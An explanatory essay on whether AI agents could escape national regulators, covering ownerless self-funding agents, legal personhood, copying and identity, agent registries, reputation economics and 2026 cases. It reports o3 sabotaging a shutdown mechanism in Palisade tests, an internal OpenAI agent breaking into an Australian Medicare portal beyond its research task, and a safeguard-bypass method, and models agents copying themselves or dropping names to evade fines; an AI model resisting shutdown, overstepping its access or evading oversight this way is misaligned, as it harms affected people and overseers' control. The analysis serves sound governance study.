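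A regulator could keep hold of an A-corp more easily than an ordinary agent-run firm in one respect, because the public record would name its owners. Its assets would give the regulator less leverage, since a bookkeeping firm that runs on rented servers may own little that a court could seize. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want the law to be able to reach an A-corp's compute, but if the A-corp rents that compute from a host whose data center is in Singapore, the regulator needs help from Singapore or the host.

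An A-corp's owners could also live abroad. The regulator would then have, from the public record, the names and addresses of people it could not arrest. If the agents' home country required an A-corp and a neighbouring country did not, a founder could register an ordinary company there and serve the same clients. The home country could forbid its residents to deal with AI-run businesses that have no A-corp, but this would put the burden of complying on the clients.

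### An agent that pays its own way

The alternative in the third premise is that an agent needs no owner. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. This is close to the ownerless agent in the bookkeeping example, except that a self-sovereign agent may still have a known founder who takes some of the profit.

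Such an agent has to earn its keep. Qu and colleagues express this as a condition that expected revenue, E[R], must at least equal operating costs over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inf</sub> + C<sub>tool</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>tx</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub>

The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. An ordinary firm has to meet a similar condition, but its owners can put in more money during a bad month, while an ownerless agent has only its savings.

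The best-known evidence on whether agents can earn this much is discouraging but old. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work, found in 2025 that the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Many were in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, which are harder for agents than writing code. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Qu and colleagues mention a 100,000-line program that Anthropic's agents wrote in 2026 with very little human guidance.

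An agent with a low success rate can still make a profit, because agents can be very cheap to run. If a freelance job pays $400 and an agent succeeds one time in 40, it earns an average of $10 per attempt. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations, so the agent could spend about ten hours on each attempt before losing money. However, clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer that failed 39 times out of 40.

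Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, running continuously for a week costs $168, which would leave $32. This is a single case, which the agent's creator reported on LinkedIn, and thousands of similar agents would compete for the same readers. Other agents have relied on meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on online attention. Qu and colleagues consider these agents fragile because most have no other source of income and a platform can change its rules.

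Bookkeeping would be a steadier business. Suppose the ownerless agent rents a whole server to run the trillion-parameter model, so that it doesn't depend on another company for access to it. At $24 an hour, the server would cost about $17,500 a month. If each client paid $100 a month, the agent would need 175 clients to cover the rent. With 300 clients, it would have about $12,500 left for tools, fees and mistakes. An agent that used a smaller model, or bought access to a shared one, could break even with far fewer clients.

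It is harder to say whether 300 businesses would give their accounts to a bookkeeping agent with no owner than whether the agent could do the work. Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long periods, partly because small early errors build up over a long job. They also noted that no good test measured both what agents earn and what they cost. But they argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time, and that a narrow kind of profitable work would be enough.

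### What a wallet can replace

An ownerless agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet to receive fees, save and pay bills without proving that it is a person, so the wallet can replace much of what a bank account does. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and name two newer systems, AP2 and x402, that let software make payments. An agent that relies on these options still has far fewer suppliers to choose from than a customer with a bank card.

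A wallet does not make the agent a legal person. If a server host took the agent's money and then refused to provide the server, the agent could not sue. If the agent kept a client's fees and did no work, the client could not easily sue the agent either, though they might be able to sue whoever launched it or made money from it. This risk is tolerable for an agent that deals only in small payments, because neither side has much to lose, but a client with a year of accounts at stake might not accept it.

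A wallet also cannot hold a licence, and the signature rule requires a licensed human accountant. An ownerless agent could pay one to sign. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. But an agent that hired a local accountant to check and sign each entry would be obeying the rule at the same cost as everyone else, and the regulator would have someone to question.

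Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is one of the closest existing examples. In a 2025 headline, the BBC described it as a crypto millionaire "fighting to become a person". If the headline is accurate, the chatbot or the people around it still wanted it to have legal personality even though it had plenty of money.

An agent with no formal owner may also still pay its developer. Qu and colleagues compare three ways to divide the money that copies of an agent earn. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all the copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. An enforcer that traced those payments could treat the recipient as the owner. An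 agent with no owner even in this sense would more likely come from someone who wanted to run an experiment or make a point than from someone who wanted to get rich.

### Assets and a way to stop the agent

Some people would solve this by making the agent itself a legal person, but Rajagopalan (2026) replies that personhood without a human the law can reach provides neither assets nor a way to stop the agent.

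Legal personhood would not give an agent the assets to pay a judgment. If the ownerless bookkeeping agent became a legal person and then made an error that cost a client $50,000, the client could sue it and win. But if the agent had $2,000 in its wallet, the client would get at most $2,000, and only if someone could make the agent pay.

A human owner would not necessarily have to pay it either. The shareholders of an ordinary company usually risk only what they have invested, so if the agent-run firm had $2,000 in the bank, the client might recover no more from the firm than from the agent. But a court can sometimes hold human owners or directors personally responsible, particularly for fraud, and owners who want to stay in business have a reason to buy insurance.

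Governments could require the same of an agent. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited kind of legal personality that would let a court fine an agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, money set aside in advance to pay claims. A $50,000 bond would have covered the client's whole loss. A bond answers half of Rajagopalan's objection, but somebody has to make sure the agent posts it before starting work. An agent trying to avoid the country's rules would be unlikely to post one voluntarily, and even an honest agent might struggle to find an insurer.

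Rajagopalan's point about stopping the agent is harder to answer. If the regulator ordered the agent-run firm to stop serving local clients, its shareholders could switch the agents off, and they could go to prison if they refused. If the regulator gave the same order to an ownerless agent with legal personality, the order would be valid and the agent might follow it, but there would be nobody to punish if it didn't. The court could dissolve the agent's company, and the software would then lose its right to sue and perhaps its bank account, but it could keep running.

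The regulator could instead go to the agent's host or to a company that holds its money. It could do that whether or not the agent was a legal person, so legal personality adds little to the regulator's powers. Qu and colleagues also worry that legal personality would let people profit from harm while the agent takes the blame. They would rather let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and also keep the people who launch it or benefit from it liable. Even an agent without an owner would then have people answerable for it.

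### How far the owner's location fixes the agent's

An agent can run in a different country from its owner, but the owner's home determines which government can most easily control the agent. The two shareholders can live in the capital while their agents work in Singapore, and they could move the agents to Brazil the next day without moving themselves. The regulator could still fine the shareholders, and a court could order them to obey the signature rule wherever the servers are. LoPucki similarly argues that a company controlled by a human cannot fully escape its old government until that human moves too.

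In this respect the agent-run firm is about as mobile as its owners, who have homes and families like the owners of an ordinary firm. It is still easier to move than an ordinary firm because it has fewer staff to relocate. The owners could also sell the firm to someone abroad, which would put it out of the regulator's reach without anyone having to move. But they would need a buyer willing to pay a fair price for a business that was avoiding the law, and a government can block a sale, as China did with Manus.

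An agent with no owner has no such tie, but it loses access to banks, courts and most ordinary suppliers. It can regain some of that access by finding a company to act through, though most countries would then require a human director or representative. The agent could choose a country whose government was unlikely to help the regulator. For example, if a nominee in the Cayman Islands acted for a bookkeeping agent, the Cayman authorities could reach the nominee, but the regulator could do very little unless those authorities cooperated or the nominee travelled to the regulator's country.

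## Whether identity, reputation and customers move too

Suppose someone copies the ownerless bookkeeping agent, including its weights and whole running state, from a server in the capital to one in Singapore. Both copies now run and remember every client. The agent might have moved, stayed where it was or become two agents. The argument's fourth premise, that a departing agent keeps its identity and customers, depends on which of these happened.

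### Copying and moving

Before the agent was copied, clients had rated it excellent. The regulator had fined it for leaving out an accountant's signature and banned it from working for local companies.

If someone deletes the original as soon as the copy works, the agent has effectively moved. Only one agent then has the memory, money and clients, so the fine, the ban and the rating should all still apply to it in Singapore.

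If the original keeps running after the agent is copied, two agents share the same past. The regulator should be able to collect the fine from whichever copy has the money. Otherwise the agent could escape any fine by copying itself and sending the copy its savings. The ban should cover both copies, since they have the same weights and instructions and would probably both leave out the signature.

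The rating is harder to assign. It predicts how well an agent will work, and on the first day it does so equally well for both copies. But it also gives the agent something to lose if it cheats a client. If ten copies each keep the full rating, one can cheat and the other nine will still be rated well. The rating would deter cheating properly only if all ten lost it together.

The two copies may also come to differ. Suppose that over a year the Singapore copy switches to a newer model, takes on shipping companies as clients and starts making mistakes. Both copies should still answer for the old fine, but new fines and ratings should follow only the copy that earned them. The old ratings would become a less reliable guide to either copy. *How to Count AIs* compares such changes to the ship of Theseus, whose planks sailors replace one by one, and finds no clear point at which an altered AI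 becomes a new agent.

An agent-run firm largely avoids the puzzle because the firm answers for every copy of its agent, much as an ordinary firm answers for two employees doing the same job. An ownerless agent has nobody to answer for its copies.

### Who was behind it, and which agent did it

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will need both thin identification, which finds the person behind an AI's action, and thick identification, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units that each have coherent goals. Finding the person may not help, because they may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't watch every decision an agent makes. They point out that when a shop worker is violent, the law punishes the worker as well as, or instead of, the shop.

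They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why it matters where one agent ends and another begins. Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna might confess to Betty's offences, or hand her own assets to Betty so that a court couldn't seize them. The court would then have to punish both twins to deter either.

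The regulator should treat the two copies of the bookkeeping agent as one agent if each copy's goal is only that some copy serves the clients. If each copy instead aims to serve the clients itself, the two are rivals, and a fine on one will not deter the other.

Limited evidence suggests that models' behavior depends somewhat on whether other copies of them would survive. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that they were the only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. But the effect was fairly small, the models date from 2025, and an agent running a business might behave differently.

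*The Static Agent Assumption* objects that thick identification assumes that agents have a stable character. It argues that how much an agent acts on its own intentions can change during a single task, so a penalty designed for an agent that weighs consequences may fail during the routine steps where most of the harm occurs. The paper would instead trace responsibility to whoever configured the agent with the harmful objective, though it still supports a public registry.

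The objection applies more to deterring agents than to collecting debts from them. A company still owes its fines after new managers change all its plans, and an agent's wallet could likewise stay liable after the agent's behaviour changes. But a fine can deter an agent only if the agent takes it into account when it acts, and a good rating is a poor guide to what an agent will do if its behaviour is unstable.

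### An identity that can travel

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a way to make an agent's identity portable, which came out of a workshop in August 2026. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent registers with an independent registry, which links it to a legal person who answers for it.
2. The registry gives it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's license plate, this reveals little by itself but lets others trace the person responsible.
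3. The agent files a profile, which names its model, its provider and its principal, and sets out what it has permission to do.
4. Each client decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask about particular parts of the profile.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal process can force the disclosure of private details.

A client in the capital could use a bookkeeping agent's identifier to confirm that it had permission to file tax returns, without learning who the firm's shareholders were. The identifier wouldn't depend on the server's location, so the agent-run firm could keep it after moving to Singapore. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expect customers to deal more readily with agents that have a legal person behind them, but warn that collecting information about that person creates privacy risks.

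Privacy can conflict with reputation as well. Hadfield and colleagues call their identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, each website sees a different pairwise identifier for the same user, so websites can't use it to match their records. If agents' identifiers worked that way, clients could not use them to learn about an agent's bad work for earlier clients unless the registry connected the records.

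Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, also records the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the deployer gets some legal protection. Full registration adds a bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. Werbach hopes these records will let insurers price an agent's risk, so that the system can sustain itself without a government mandate.

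An open blockchain registry requires much less. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for such registries, an agent's identity is a digital token with a globally unique number. The standard also defines registries for client feedback and for independent checks on an agent's work. The identity and feedback registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working registry of independent checks on the blockchains it studied.

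| Registry | What an agent could take abroad | Who could probably withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues' proposal | Identifier and profile, linked to a legal person | The registry, or the principal who authorised the agent |
| Werbach's proposal | Identifier and, at higher tiers, a legal record and a bond | Whoever governs the registry |
| Open blockchain registry | Token and public feedback | Perhaps nobody, though marketplaces could ignore it |

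Only the blockchain registry would accept an ownerless agent without a legal person behind it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) say that the registry provides a "protocol identity" but no "economic identity". Clients can see that the same token did two jobs, but not who would pay if the second went wrong.

Because the token is transferable, they can't be sure that the same agent did both jobs either. A careless agent could buy a careful one's token and inherit its ratings. People can sell a respected company too, but the buyer also takes on its debts.

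An identity is also usable abroad only where other countries recognise it. *How to Count AIs* suggests that governments should recognise each other's registered agents, as they already do with companies. If the bookkeeping country refused to recognise agents on Singapore's register, the firm could keep its Singapore identifier but might need a second one to serve its old clients.

### Keeping a name or starting again

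An agent that keeps its identity when it moves abroad brings its unpaid fines and complaints along with its good record. It can leave all of these behind by dropping its identity, but it then arrives without a reputation.

Economists studied this choice before AI agents could make it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how people on the early internet could trust each other when anyone could change names freely. Their model pairs players at random in each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

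If players can't change their names, everyone can see who cheated in the last round and refuse to cooperate with them, which deters cheating. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new one. Established players protect themselves by making newcomers "pay their dues", as Friedman and Resnick put it. Newcomers cooperate with established players, even though established players sometimes cheat them.

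Suppose a share α of the players leaves for good after each round, and the same number of new ones arrives. In a large group where mistakes are very rare, established players have to cheat newcomers with probability

q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

to make changing names unprofitable. If 10% leave each round, α is 0.1 and q is about 0.58. A newcomer then loses 0.05 points in its first round on average, while an established player gains 1.06. Cheating another established player brings one extra point now, but the cheat has to start the next round as a newcomer, which costs 1.11 points. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game by then, so the expected cost is also one point, just enough to cancel the gain.

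The average player stays for ten rounds and would earn 10 points if everyone always cooperated, but earns 9.47 with the dues. Honest newcomers lose these points too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Distrusting newcomers only after someone had cheated would be fairer, but in a large group someone makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would still be distrusted almost all the time. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement with free names can do much better than the dues.

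The cost is a larger share of earnings when players come and go quickly. If a quarter of them left after each round, it would rise from about 5% of total earnings to 14%. Many agents may run only briefly, so honest newcomers could struggle in a market full of them.

The model assumes that everyone sees a true record of what each player did. Ratings on open blockchain registries are much less reliable. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on three blockchains, more than 98% of feedback records included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust. An agent that could use its own copies as reviewers might skip the dues, and sensible clients would then stop relying on the ratings.

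### What a good name is worth to the bookkeeping agent

The ownerless bookkeeping agent from the earlier example has 300 clients who each pay $100 a month. Suppose it takes their money and starts again under a new name, gaining 25 clients at the beginning of each month. It would get back to 300 clients in the twelfth month, after losing $165,000 in fees.

If each client had left $300 with the agent for a tax payment, it could steal $90,000, so cheating would not be worth it. If each had left $1,000, it could steal $300,000 and come out $135,000 ahead. Gatta and colleagues conclude more generally that a better reputation brings in more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more to steal.

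One proposal is to require a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In this case, any deposit above $135,000 would make cheating unprofitable. But the deposit would tie up money that an honest agent could have used, and someone would have to decide when the agent had cheated.

An honest agent starting from nothing would also earn $165,000 less in its first year than an established rival. If its server cost $17,500 a month, it would lose $52,500 before breaking even in the seventh month. The cheat could cover those losses with stolen money, but the honest agent would need savings or a backer.

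Copying could make it easier for an AI agent to start over after cheating its clients. The agent could run a second copy under another name for a year and let it build up its own clients before the first copy cheats. A human fraudster could also prepare a second business, but would have to do much of the work twice.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much power the agent's good name gives the regulator. If the agent could escape a $50,000 fine only by abandoning its name, it would do better to pay. It would gain by starting again under a new name only if the fine exceeded $165,000 or it had a second name ready.

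This assumes that clients care whether the agent has paid its fine. Many may have chosen the agent because it skips the accountant's signature and charges less, so they might not mind that it was fined for skipping the signature and hasn't paid. Clients punish agents for errors and theft much more readily than for breaking a rule they also dislike. So an agent on a blockchain registry could ignore the fine and keep an excellent rating, although the regulator would still know from a lasting identifier which agent to look for.

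Friedman and Resnick considered other ways to discourage people from changing names. An entry fee works if everyone has similar means, but a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them only one identifier per market. With encryption, it can do this without learning which identifier belongs to whom.

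This would be harder with agents, because the intermediary has to know whether an applicant has applied before, and a thousand copies of one agent might count as one applicant or as a thousand. Issuing one identifier per company wouldn't help much, because companies are cheap to form. The intermediary could instead issue one to each human owner to use for all their agents, but an agent without an owner would have to borrow someone else's.

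### What firms take with them

An ordinary firm can keep its name when it moves, and its contracts generally continue if it converts to a foreign company. But its licence to practise may not be valid in the new country, and it may need to register its trademark there. A bookkeeping firm, for example, may also lose clients who trust a particular bookkeeper if that person stays behind and joins a rival.

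The agent-run firm doesn't have this last problem. Its clients would deal with the same agents, which would remember them just as well from Singapore. Of the three businesses, it can probably keep its customers most easily, because it has a legal identity and can copy its workforce, though it would also keep its debts.

Firms can drop their identities too. The owners of an indebted company can close it and open another with the same staff and equipment. But creditors and regulators can often find the people involved, and some countries disqualify directors who do this. An ownerless agent that dropped its identity would have no director to disqualify.

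An agent-run business gains little reputation of its own from using an open-weight model. If Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes known as a good bookkeeper, every business that uses it benefits. Clients would choose between those businesses based on price, how each one checks its work and whether it pays for its mistakes. These qualities belong to the business, and it can't prove them by copying the model's weights.

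Some customer relationships also depend on a platform. If the bookkeeping agent found its clients through a local online marketplace, the marketplace would control its account and ratings. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, argues for portable credentials so that agents would not depend on a platform in this way. But a platform might still refuse to admit an agent that had them. Chaffer would let platforms decide where an agent may act, and let users decide whom it acts for. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a shopping agent that bought goods for its users on Amazon's site. Perplexity said the agent had its users' permission. Amazon said the agent also needed Amazon's permission and accused it of posing as a human customer.

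### Work that needs a lasting identity

Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more identification from agents in riskier transactions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent has little need for a lasting identity if the client can check its work before paying, for example by testing software or verifying a proof by computer. Gatta and colleagues describe a blockchain standard, ERC-8183, under which the client deposits the payment in advance and an evaluator releases or refunds it once the agent has submitted the work. Clients could then hire an agent they knew nothing about, as long as they trusted the evaluator.

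Very small payments also require little trust, because a client that pays a fraction of a cent for each piece of data can stop buying after the first bad one.

Bookkeeping is different because the client may not discover a mistake until a tax inspector visits two years later. The client also hands over confidential records, and sometimes money, and the law may require a licence. An agent needs a lasting identity for this work and for lending, insurance, medical advice and managing investments. Translation and design fall in between, since a client can order a small sample first.

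Many businesses combine both kinds of work. A licensed accounting firm could remove the names from its clients' invoices, pay anonymous agents abroad to sort them, and check a sample of the results before signing the accounts. Most of the labour would then be done outside the country, but the firm would keep the licence, the clients and the liability.

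## When one enforcer's rules would become optional

The argument's fifth premise is that an agent that has gone abroad is beyond the reach of the enforcer it left. But an enforcer can lose some of its reach and keep the rest, so a business deciding whether to go would compare the cost of escaping a rule with the cost of obeying it. Leaving pays only if

c > k + m + d + r + ps

These are all yearly amounts:

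- c is what the rule costs a business that obeys it.
- k is the cost of relocating, divided by the number of years the business expects to stay away.
- m is the profit it loses by giving up customers in the country.
- d is the extra cost of operating from abroad, such as a more expensive host.
- r is the profit it loses because new customers don't trust it yet.
- ps is the chance p that the enforcer still manages to punish it, multiplied by the sanction s.

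Suppose the signature rule covers all bookkeeping done inside the country, and also the accounts of resident companies wherever their bookkeeper is. To escape the rule completely, a business must then move its work abroad and drop its local clients. Obeying costs 50 a year. If the two firms moved, their owners would stay in the capital, where the regulator might argue that the rule still binds them as nationals, so they would face a one in five chance of a fine of 100. The ownerless agent runs on servers in the capital, but all its clients live in other countries. These figures are invented, and their unit doesn't matter.

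| Yearly cost of leaving | Ordinary firm | Agent-run firm | Ownerless agent with no local customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation (k) | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost local market (m) | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Higher running costs (d) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost reputation (r) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Remaining risk of punishment (ps) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 185 | 107 | 27 |
| Best choice if obeying costs 50 | Stay | Stay | Leave |

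Cheap relocation saves the agent-run firm 78 a year. That isn't enough to make it leave, but it lowers the most it would accept in costs from a rule before moving to 107 a year, compared with 185 for the ordinary firm. A rule that cost 150 a year would drive out the agent-run firm but not the ordinary one. If most of a country's firms ran on agents, its government could impose fewer expensive rules without losing firms, though firms would still obey the cheaper ones.

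With these figures, local clients matter most. Without them, the agent-run firm's total would fall to 47 and it would leave. If it kept them and could relocate for free, its total would be 105 and it would stay. An ownerless agent with the same local clients would face a total of 87, so it would stay too. Having no owner saves the agent 20 a year, compared with 60 for having no local clients.

A harsher sanction would change this. If the fine were 500, a one in five chance of paying it would cost 100 a year on average, and the firm's owners would tie the firm to the country more strongly than its clients did. An owner who risked prison might give the risk even more weight.

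The agent-run firm could also cheat by moving its servers and secretly keeping its clients. It would lose no local business, but the regulator could question any of those clients. If this raised the chance of punishment to 80%, the total would be 2 + 0 + 10 + 15 + 80, which is 107 again. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of punishment stayed below 23%. So far, Clearview's chance of having to pay its European fines has probably been lower than that.

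### Where an enforcer's reach comes from

An enforcer can have five kinds of reach over an agent, and each affects a different part of the test.

| Source of reach | What the enforcer can do | What it raises | Who escapes it most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware on its territory | Inspect, seize or disconnect servers | p, until the agent moves | Anyone who can rent a server elsewhere |
| Nationality of the developer or owner | Order a developer to cut off access, or punish an owner | d for users of a closed model, p and s for owners | An ownerless agent with an open-weight model |
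| The customers' market | Forbid clients to use the agent | m | An agent whose customers live elsewhere |
| Chip supply | Decide who may buy chips | d | A small agent that needs few chips |
| Registration | Strike off a company, or refuse a licence or identifier | r and m | An agent whose clients don't care who it is |

A country's power to enforce its rules through the servers on its territory is the easiest kind to escape, because a small business can rent a server in another country within minutes. The new host country gains that power, but it may have no interest in enforcing a foreign accounting rule.

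Regulating AI agents through the market they sell to is much harder to escape, but it works only if clients obey the regulator. A company that files its accounts with the tax authority every year would struggle to hide who prepared them, while someone who buys an AI-written essay or an hour of chat could easily hide the purchase.

Similarly, striking an agent's company off the register hurts only if hosts, banks or clients check the register before dealing with the company.

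### Four enforcers compared

The United States has all five kinds of reach. Most AI compute is on its territory, its companies run many of the data centers in other countries and design most of the chips, and several of the leading developers are American. An agent would need an open-weight model, a host with no American owner, and customers elsewhere to avoid US reach completely. A small bookkeeping agent could manage that if it accepted a somewhat older model and a smaller market. A business that needed a thousand servers would struggle to do it outside China.

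The European Union has less compute and fewer leading developers, so it relies more on its market. Its AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act has no rule about accountants' signatures, but a signature rule with the same scope would cover an agent in Singapore that prepared the accounts of a company in Lyon, so moving the agent there from Paris would not exempt it. The EU would still need someone to punish, and that would probably have to be the Lyon company if the agent had no owner or assets in Europe.

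Companies do sometimes give up European customers, at least for a while. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI models in the EU, blaming legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold. Nussbaum cites an earlier case in which OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy. These companies stopped offering their products, or never started, without having to move any of their operations.

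China has strong reach at home through its hardware, its developers and a market that it keeps largely closed to foreign AI systems. Google and Meta gave up much of that market rather than follow Chinese censorship laws. China's reach abroad is less consistent. It can still block the sale of a company whose founders have left, as the Manus case shows, but it cannot recall the open-weight models that its labs have published. An agent in Brazil that runs on one of those models may have no other connection to China.

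A small state, such as the country in the bookkeeping example, can usually enforce its rules only through its residents and its market. Whether the market's size matters depends on the kind of rule. The signature rule adds a cost for each client, so a firm with ten clients in the country faces the same choice about each of them as a firm with a thousand. An annual audit of the firm's AI model would cost the same however many clients the firm had. If the audit cost 50 a year, a foreign firm that earned 60 in the country would pay for it, and one that earned 5 would drop its clients there. Small states can therefore impose rules with a cost per client more easily than rules with a large fixed cost, unless they act with their neighbours.

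### Evasion and the response to it

The test treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but a regulator that sees businesses escaping can try harder to catch them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the result as a game that the players take in turns:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If some evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad.
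4. A company that finds the rules too costly can withdraw from the market.

The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies evading while others comply, or with companies leaving the market. Lancieri and colleagues expect companies to comply when evasion costs more than obeying, or when they fear the government will get tougher later.

That fear can be strong enough to make a firm obey even when tougher enforcement is unlikely. In the invented example, the agent-run firm has moved its servers and secretly kept its clients. If the regulator does little about it, the chance of punishment might be 20%, and cheating would cost the firm 47 a year, slightly less than obeying. If the regulator steps up enforcement and the chance rises to 80%, cheating would cost 107. The firm should therefore obey from the start if it sees more than a 5% chance that the regulator will get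 tougher.

The threat has to be believable, though. Pursuing one small bookkeeping firm across a border could easily cost a regulator more than it gains, and the firm's owners would know this. Agents could worsen the problem by making firms cheap to start, since a regulator that has the budget to pursue ten large firms may not have enough to pursue ten thousand small ones. The regulator would do better to act against something the small firms all share, such as a cloud company, a payment service or the tax authority's filing system.

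Some governments may not want to enforce their rules at all. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the EU's data protection law. If they are right, the companies made the law nearly optional without leaving Ireland. Ireland hosts many of these companies, and a government that fears losing a mobile industry may enforce its rules less strictly. Agent-run firms could threaten to leave more often than ordinary firms because their threats would be more credible.

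Evasion and withdrawal affect the people a rule protects differently. If the bookkeeping firm secretly keeps its clients, they get unsigned accounts despite the law. If it drops them, companies in the country have fewer bookkeepers to choose from, but none of them gets unsigned accounts from that firm, so the rule has still protected them even though the firm has escaped it. The government fails only if it also wanted to control the firm's work for clients elsewhere, or to keep the firm's jobs and taxes.

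Lancieri and colleagues also describe four ways the contest between countries could develop. Many countries could keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion. They could harmonise their rules by treaty. One large market could set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its rule on chargers led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Or countries could insist on entirely separate systems, forcing companies to build a different product for each or abandon some markets.

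They expect countries to act independently on the matters they care about most, such as compute and training data, and to cooperate selectively within blocs of allies. An agent looking for a refuge would then find more governments that didn't want to help the enforcer it left. But it would also be harder to serve customers in one bloc from a server in another, so each refuge would be worth less.

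### The order to Anthropic

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act through a developer. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

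CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers anyway to be sure it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

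Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed. It believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the software flaws found with this method were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

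Anthropic would have had to give up a great deal to escape the order. It is an American company with American managers, and it needs chips and customers that the US government can cut off. Even if it could have copied its weights abroad in an hour, almost everything else it needs would have stayed behind.

Suppose the agent-run bookkeeping firm had been using Fable 5 from Singapore. Its agents would have stopped that evening, although it had broken no rule and neither its owners nor its server was in the United States. But the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the firm could have switched to one of those or to a competitor's. It would have had to work with a less capable model for eighteen days. The order would not have affected an agent that ran an open-weight model on its own server.

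The United States therefore had very strong reach over the developer and much weaker reach over the people who used its models.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

A week after the order to Anthropic, an agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

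OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

In this case the agent acted across a border without anyone relocating, and Australia had to decide what to do about a company headquartered in another country. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*). An inquiry was to consider whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts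 Rebuke From Prime Minister*). By November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

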